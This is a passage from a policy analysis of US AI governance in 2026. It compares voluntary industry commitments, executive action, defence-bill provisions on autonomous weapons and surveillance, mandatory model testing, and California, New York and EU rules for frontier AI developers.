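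The same uncertainty makes the accord fragile when a developer and the government are in dispute. Anthropic signed it four days after losing to the Pentagon in the D.C. Circuit. If that dispute resumed, the company would have to decide how frankly to report incidents to a task force whose vice chair had already cited its conduct against it.

### Why a promise may hold without a court

Companies do keep promises that nobody can enforce, and for reasons that have little to do with morals.

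A good reputation is worth money to a company whose customers must trust it with their data. Protests from staff and customers got OpenAI's surveillance clause tightened within days, but those people could read the clause, and they cannot watch an audit. Suppose an honest audit would delay a new model by a month and cost the developer $300 million in sales, while being caught skipping it would cost $2 billion. If the chance of exposure is 10%, skipping the audit costs $200 million on average, which is less than the cost of doing it. At 20%, skipping costs $400 million on average, and the audit is cheaper. The accord would therefore be much stronger if the companies had to publish who their auditors are, what access they had and what they concluded.

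Competitors are better placed than customers to notice a broken promise. Engineers move between the six companies, and each company studies the others' models closely. A company that had paid for a serious audit would be glad to point out that its rival had not. This check works only while most of the six comply. If all six find audits slow and annoying, none has a reason to complain about the others, and each can argue that it would lose ground if it alone waited for an audit. Companies outside the accord, such as Moonshot in China, add to the pressure not to wait, whatever the six do.

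Some companies may comply because they expect something worse if they don't. The accord mentions future laws, and a firm with a working system of audits has a good argument that Congress needn't design one. This incentive depends on a believable threat of legislation, which turned out to be missing in 2023. The Biden administration talked of legislation alongside the commitments, but no general federal law followed, and two years later most of the companies had disclosed nothing to show that they protected their model weights. The incentive is also weak when a company is sure a law is coming, because it gains little by behaving well to prevent it.

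Investors may eventually provide the firmest support for the accord's commitments. A company that sells shares to the public must not mislead buyers about anything important, and shareholders can sue if it does. Google's parent company, Meta and Nvidia already have that duty, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when its draft prospectus leaked in September. If Anthropic told investors that an independent auditor checks its models, it would take on a legal risk that it does not take on by saying the same thing in the accord.

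Investor law punishes false statements but does little about dangerous conduct that a company discloses. Anthropic warned in its draft that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", Basu reported. Such a warning protects the company from investors who later claim they didn't know. A listed developer could also drop its auditor and disclose it, and its shareholders might approve if its models then came out sooner. OpenAI has put off selling shares to the public until it can "make confident safety decisions". The delay may be prudent, but until it ends, public shareholders can't hold the company to what it says about safety.

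### The case for staying flexible

Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the signing, according to Robles's *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (2026). The White House had made much the same argument in June, writing in *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) that government "should partner with innovators – not stifle them".

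A dislike of regulation only partly explains this. Precise rules can also go out of date quickly, as Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations shows. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, then by June 2026, 32 months after the order, a developer could match a model right at the threshold with a sixteenth of the computing power, or about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, and would not have to report it. A regulation with the same threshold would have missed a growing share of the models it was meant to catch, until officials repeated the whole procedure to lower it.

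Speed also matters. The White House went from a signature to dated commitments in 65 days, while the 2024 purchasing memo took 180 days just to begin applying to new tenders. There is also no settled method yet for auditing a frontier model, and even METR's experienced reviewers had trouble with Anthropic's report. If a government wrote today's audit methods into a binding rule, companies might have to keep using poor methods for years.

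These are good reasons to keep the technical standards easy to change, but weaker reasons to leave the duty optional. The government could require developers to hire an independent auditor and publish its conclusions, while leaving the tests to people who can update them every few months. The companies have said they will do all this even if no one requires it. If they do, a requirement would add little beyond legal work and paperwork, though the paperwork might make them more guarded about what they tell the auditor.

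The need for flexibility doesn't explain the remaining gaps in the accord either. The six companies and the task force could have defined "critical areas" in December and changed the definition in March. They could also have set a date for the first audit reports and moved it if the work proved harder than expected.

### From a promise to a regulation

A formal regulation takes longer to make and to undo than anything else the executive branch can issue. The agency normally has to take public comments and give reasons for the final text, and it has to do both again to repeal the regulation. A court can strike the regulation down if the agency exceeded the powers Congress gave it, and can block a repeal if the agency's reasons are inadequate. This protection against repeal covers only finished rules, so it did not apply to the reporting rule that the Commerce Department abandoned.

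| Instrument | Who can change it alone | How fast | Who can enforce it | After a quarrel or an election |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A company's public promise | The company | The same day | Nobody directly; the Federal Trade Commission if the company deceived customers | Can outlast an election, with no guarantee that the company keeps it |
| The 2026 accord | Any signatory, for itself | The same day | Nobody directly; officials can apply pressure through other powers | Untested |
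| A testing agreement | Either side, by ending its cooperation | Probably days or weeks | Nobody outside the agreement | CAISI's survived a change of president, with new terms, and Anthropic's survived the Pentagon's exclusion of the company |
| A contract term | The government, by ending the contract | Weeks | Either party, usually for money | Anthropic's Pentagon agreement did not survive a quarrel |
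| An executive order | The president | The same day | The president, over agencies | Biden's ended on his successor's first day |
| A budget office memo | The Office of Management and Budget | 70 days in 2025 | The same office, over agencies | Much of the text survived, with a new deadline |
| GSA's AI clause, as a class deviation | GSA, for future contracts | Days or weeks | Agencies, against contractors that signed it | Stays in signed contracts, but new ones may omit it |
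| A formal regulation | The agency, after taking comments and giving reasons | Often a year or more | The agency and the courts | Usually survives a quarrel, and outlasts an election until new officials finish replacing it |

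## What legislation can settle

A statute lasts longer than a regulation because no official, agency or company can change it alone. Repealing one takes a vote of both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override a veto. Until repeal, it binds every administration and supplier, including suppliers that would have refused the same terms in a contract.

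A statute can also apply to companies that don't sell to the government. Congress could require every developer to report an incident like the July attack on an open-source project, and fine those that don't. The Pentagon can impose such a duty only on companies it does business with, which is part of Tillipman's case against regulation by contract.

But the executive branch still has to carry out the statute. In April 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law the following January. President Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce it, and the app kept running for about a year while his administration arranged a sale. In a smaller example of the same problem, Hegseth's letters to Congress about Anthropic left out a discussion the law requires.

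### How Section 889 became a duty

Congress has excluded suppliers by statute before. Section 889 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2019 names five Chinese companies: the telephone-network equipment makers Huawei and ZTE, the radio maker Hytera, and the surveillance-camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. It bars agencies from buying the companies' equipment as a substantial or essential component of any system, and from contracting with a business that uses such equipment, even if only in an office that does no government work.

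It took two years to turn that text into working rules.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 13 August 2018 | Trump signs the act |
| 13 August 2019 | The ban on buying takes effect, and officials publish the purchasing rule the same day |
| 14 July 2020 | Officials publish the rule on contractors' own use |
| 13 August 2020 | The ban on use takes effect |

The rules require a contractor to state whether it supplies or uses the banned equipment. It must first make a "reasonable inquiry", which means checking the information it already has and doesn't require hiring an auditor. If it finds banned equipment during a contract, it has one business day to report it and ten more to explain what it is doing about it. A contractor that lies can face triple damages under the False Claims Act. Only the ban on supplying the equipment, not the ban on using it, passes down to subcontractors.

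Contractors had 30 days to prepare for the second rule. Congress had not defined "use". Some Hikvision and Dahua cameras were sold under other companies' brands, so a firm could have one in a warehouse without knowing. Firms with offices abroad sometimes had no practical alternative to a network built by Huawei, and an exception for roaming and interconnection only partly solved this problem. The Pentagon itself needed a temporary waiver to keep making low-risk purchases.

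Huawei sued, arguing that Congress had punished it by name without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. A federal judge in Texas dismissed the case in February 2020. The ban has since stayed in force through two changes of president, partly because Congress wrote the starting dates into the act, so officials could not put them off. The Commerce Department's reporting rule for large training runs had no such date in law, and the department never finished it.

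A similar ban on AI models would be harder to comply with, because a model inside a product isn't labelled. Air Force contractors had trouble finding out which of their suppliers used Claude. Congress has nevertheless begun restricting models. The defence act for fiscal 2026 limits the Pentagon's use of some Chinese AI, including DeepSeek's, and a Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 would add ten more companies by name. One is Moonshot, which makes the best open-weight model. The bill lists another as "the Chinese company Mistral-rival Minimax", wording apparently copied from a journalist's description.

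*Senate Bill 4784* (Bill Sponsor, 2026) would also cover any model derived "in whole or in material part" from a banned one, including by distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. A contractor that buys a small American model cannot tell whether its developer trained it on answers from Moonshot's Kimi. Another section would help by requiring contractors to give the Pentagon a machine-readable list of the software, data and hardware behind their AI. They would have to update the list within 48 hours of a request, but they could include only what the developer tells them.

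### The defence bill for fiscal 2027

Congress does much of its lawmaking on military AI in the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year to set policy for the Pentagon. The fiscal 2026 act, now in force, requires the Pentagon to create a steering committee on the future of AI, and also covers model assessment and waivers for autonomous weapons, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Another section requires intelligence agencies to "track and evaluate" their AI, including its safety and lawfulness, as Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* reports. Those agencies largely evaluate themselves. Only people with clearances, such as inspectors general and members of a few committees, can check classified work, so the requirement has little force unless they ask about it.

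The act for fiscal 2027 is not yet law.

| Measure | Status on 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Section 889 | Law since 2018 |
| AI provisions of the fiscal 2026 act | Law |
| Senate committee's bill for fiscal 2027 | Approved in committee, 18–9, on 10 June |
| House bill for fiscal 2027 | Passed by the House on 22 July |
| Negotiated text for fiscal 2027 | Published; needs final votes and a signature |
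| Separate bills on military AI by Schiff, Gillibrand and others | Introduced in June |

#### What the Senate committee approved

Section 1647 of the committee's bill would write much of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the committee's Republican majority accepted the section, which largely follows a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons.

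The section would require the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI while keeping humans responsible for the use of force. Officials would review each weapon before development and again before troops receive it, and record failures and near misses in a central repository modelled on aviation safety reporting. The Pentagon would report to Congress every year until 2037. The section would also ban AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon, and ban autonomous weapons from using lethal force without "appropriate levels of human judgment".

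Section 1647 would fix the weakness in OpenAI's clause on autonomous weapons, which relies on a Pentagon policy that a defence secretary can rewrite. With the section in force, the clause would rely on a requirement that only Congress could remove.

The requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment" is looser than it sounds. The section defines two levels by how dangerous a failure would be, not by what a person must do. It also lists practical safeguards, such as a way for operators to stop an attack, but several apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company could therefore design a weapon that nobody can recall and argue that a stop button would be inappropriate.

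Reviews would stay valid for three years and cover any "substantially similar variant", though a frontier model may be replaced within months. If a new version counts as a similar variant, a weapon could use several models in succession under one review. The under secretary for research and engineering (currently Emil Michael) or someone else the defence secretary picks would conduct the reviews. The Pentagon's testing office would check that systems work in realistic conditions, but the Arms Control Association notes that the administration has proposed cutting its budget by two-thirds. The section also must not be read as preventing the "rapid development and deployment" of AI-based systems in a crisis or war, when commanders would most want to skip a review.

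#### The ban on surveillance

The committee's surveillance ban is much weaker than the one Anthropic wanted. It prohibits monitoring, tracking or profiling people in the United States only when the activity is "not otherwise permissible under the Constitution", and it exempts anything done in accordance with the law. The Pentagon could therefore keep feeding legally purchased records to a model, even though the ban applies "regardless of the origin of the data used".

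The ban may not cover most surveillance, because the committee limits section 1647's requirements to lethal autonomous weapons and AI used in lethal targeting. In the earlier example of an analyst who searches payment records and finds forty Americans, nobody is selecting a target for attack. A Pentagon lawyer could therefore argue that the section does not apply, even if the analyst went on to track all forty. Congress could fix this by moving the ban into its own section.

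Other proposals would go further. The Arms Control Association reports that bills from other Democratic senators had more specific protections against domestic surveillance. Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety requirements for autonomous weapons, and Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal would ban AI from nuclear targeting as well as launch decisions. An older bill, the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, would bar agencies from buying records that they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. The House passed it in 2024, but the Senate never did. The Biden administration opposed it, partly because foreign governments and private companies could still buy the same data.

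In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* (2026) urged Congress to put "robust guardrails" in the fiscal 2027 act. Supporters of the Pentagon reply that existing law and policy are enough, the same argument they made in the contract dispute.

#### From two bills to one

The House put more weight on speed. An early House Armed Services Committee draft included a framework for rapidly deploying AI models and an update to Pentagon policy on autonomous systems. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the two chambers' bills and found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate sometimes more rigid.

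The House passed its bill on 22 July after first voting down the terms of debate. LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) shows that a Senate vote to take up the committee's bill failed on 14 July, with 50 of the 60 votes it needed. Negotiators therefore worked from the House's bill and the Senate committee's version.

The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the negotiated text on 8 December. Its research provisions, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), include two modest measures: a trial of automated data-security tools for AI systems and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. Committee provisions often change or disappear in negotiations, so section 1647 should count as a proposal unless the signed act contains it. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes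 $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) suggests that the two chambers had not settled everything.

### Limits on supply chain risk designations

Congress could amend the two statutes whose different wording helped divide the courts over Anthropic's exclusion. It could require evidence of deception or hostile intent, or exempt restrictions that a supplier has published. It could also require a hearing before an exclusion takes effect, unless the Pentagon shows that waiting a week or two would be dangerous.

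The trade groups and former officials who supported Anthropic in court would presumably welcome these changes. Thayer and others who defended the Pentagon would object that intent is hard to prove, and that a published restriction can still make a weapon fail. They have a point about intent, since a real saboteur would hide it. The hearing is easier to defend because it would leave the Pentagon's powers intact and let a supplier correct mistakes like the one in Michael's memo.

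The Senate committee's bill has a section on supply chain risk information. Another section would indirectly make exclusions more visible by requiring the Pentagon to brief Congress on which models it plans to add to or remove from GenAI.mil, and to explain any change to the plan within 30 days. An official could still drop a supplier out of spite, but would have to give Congress a reason.

### Mandatory testing and the charge of capture

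In September 2025, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would require developers of the most advanced models to put them through an Energy Department testing programme before deployment, and would fine violators at least $1 million a day. Opponents in Congress blocked a mandatory-testing bill on 29 September 2026, the day six companies signed the White House accord.

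A mandate would stop developers from refusing a test, but it would not give the government enough skilled testers. A queue at the Energy Department could delay a harmless model by months. Congress could limit such delays by setting a deadline after which the developer may proceed, but an understaffed programme would then let models through untested.

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a broader law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies. The government could block risky training, and developers would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

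Axios reported in December that David Sacks had called the plan "regulatory capture". Capture occurs when companies shape regulation to suit themselves, often by making compliance too expensive for smaller rivals. The suspicion is reasonable, because Anthropic already has METR's staff inside the company and would have less to change than a competitor starting from nothing. But the most expensive duties would fall on frontier developers, including Anthropic, and a start-up that trains small models would have little to do. Congress could ensure this by exempting companies below a certain size.

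A different objection to the waiting period is that American developers could lose much of their roughly three-month lead if they had to wait 90 days at each large step and Chinese developers did not. Amodei presumably thinks the time to check a model is worth some of the lead, but the loss would be a real disadvantage, and calling the plan regulatory capture doesn't help estimate its size.

How the power to block training is used also depends on who holds it. The administration that excluded Anthropic in March could use it to punish a developer it disliked. A careful law would require written reasons, set a short time limit and let the developer challenge the decision quickly in court.

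### A public register of decisions

Federal agencies publish yearly lists of their AI uses, but these lists do not have to cover the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies. They describe the tools but not the decisions officials make about them. A reader might learn that a benefits office has an AI assistant, but not who approved its latest version or whether anyone objected.

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, propose a record that could fill this gap. They want any organisation that builds or uses frontier AI, including a government ministry, to answer five questions about each consequential decision:

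1. Who supplied the evidence?
2. Who challenged the decision beforehand, and what did they say?
3. Who decided?
4. Could anyone still stop or undo it?
5. What happened afterwards?

An independent supervisor would read the full record. The public would see a summary naming the person who made the decision. The summary would not name the people who objected, so that junior staff could speak up safely. The organisation could keep the record's contents secret for a stated reason and period, but it could not hide that the record exists.

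The hard part of designing a government register is choosing which decisions to record, since nobody could review every prompt that staff type into GenAI.mil. A workable register might cover decisions to adopt a model for a high-impact use, accept a new version, loosen a filter, waive a safeguard or exclude a supplier. It would have required the benefits office to name the official who accepted the version that counted claimants' cars as savings, and to say whether anyone had tested that version first.

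The military would object that even a bare entry can reveal something, since ten new records in one week might signal an operation. Publishing yearly totals would reduce that risk, and the full records could go to the congressional defence committees. Officials might also write their records defensively or fill in the objections afterwards. Rosenbacke and colleagues foresee this and warn that "the name is decoration" if a record can change nothing.

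The paper recommends starting with voluntary publication and leaving contracts and laws for later. Its survey of fifty older mechanisms, such as referees and second signatures, found that almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for others. But the survey covers only mechanisms that caught on, so it leaves out the voluntary rules that faded away. A company may publish its decisions to win customers' trust, but a defence secretary gains little by naming the person who overrode a warning, so for governments the law would probably have to come first.

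### California, New York and the European Union

While Congress debates, two states and the EU have put binding duties on developers.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers with the heaviest duties | More than 10²⁶ training operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same | Models presumed to pose systemic risk, above 10²⁵ operations |
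| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model | Similar | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks and protect the weights |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report without undue delay |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
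| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025 for duties on models; August 2026 for fines on their developers |
| Civilian government use | Not covered | Not covered | Covered for high-risk uses |
| Military use | Not covered | Not covered | Excluded |

If skipping an honest audit saved a developer $300 million, a $1 million fine under California's law would hardly matter. By contrast, the EU could fine a company with $20 billion in turnover up to $600 million. California's law may still work through publicity, because a developer must publish its safety framework and cannot quietly ignore it. This makes the developer's promises easier to check than they are under the White House accord.

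Neither state can tell the Pentagon how to use a model, because the Constitution prevents states from regulating the federal government's operations. California's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful federal activity. The duties on developers are vulnerable too. Trump wanted Congress to override state AI laws through the fiscal 2026 defence act, but negotiators left the measure out, MeriTalk reported. A future Congress could revive it, perhaps in exchange for a federal standard.

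The EU's act comes closer to governing public officials. An authority that uses AI to assess benefit claims, for example, will have to consider the effect on people's rights and register the use in an EU database. These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to sixteen months. The act does not apply to systems used exclusively for defence or national security, whether a ministry or a private company runs them. French law and the contract therefore govern the French forces' use of Mistral. Mistral must still meet the act's duties for models it sells generally.

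### What the new Congress could pass

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and take control in January 2027. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in a full House and 67 in a full Senate. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to reach a final vote, so Democrats would need Republican help even if Trump were willing to sign.

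The annual defence act is the best route, because a president who vetoes it also blocks much that the military wants. Trump vetoed it in December 2020, and Congress overrode him by 322 to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate. Republicans on the Senate committee have already accepted section 1647. Requirements for human judgment over weapons, for incident reports and for notice before a designation could therefore win enough support, particularly if they leave commanders some freedom.

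The Pentagon could still be slow to carry out an act that Trump signs reluctantly. Congress can respond by withholding money. Two sections of the Senate committee's bill limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering. Limiting his travel might get a late report finished, but it would not make a weapons review more thorough.

Congress can learn some of what it needs to know without passing a new law. A committee can hold hearings and subpoena documents without the president's agreement. It could demand the full contract from both OpenAI and the Pentagon to find out whether the clause on "minimal refusal rates" survived. The administration might resist in court, but OpenAI, which says the clause is gone, would have little reason to.

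Mandatory testing has some support in both parties and from the developers, but Sacks's reaction to Amodei's plan suggests that the White House would resist any version with real penalties. A ban on buying Americans' data would probably be harder to pass. The House passed the 2024 bill by 219 votes to 199, 71 short of the number needed to override a veto. The ban would have a better chance as part of a defence act, provided its supporters could keep it there through the negotiations.
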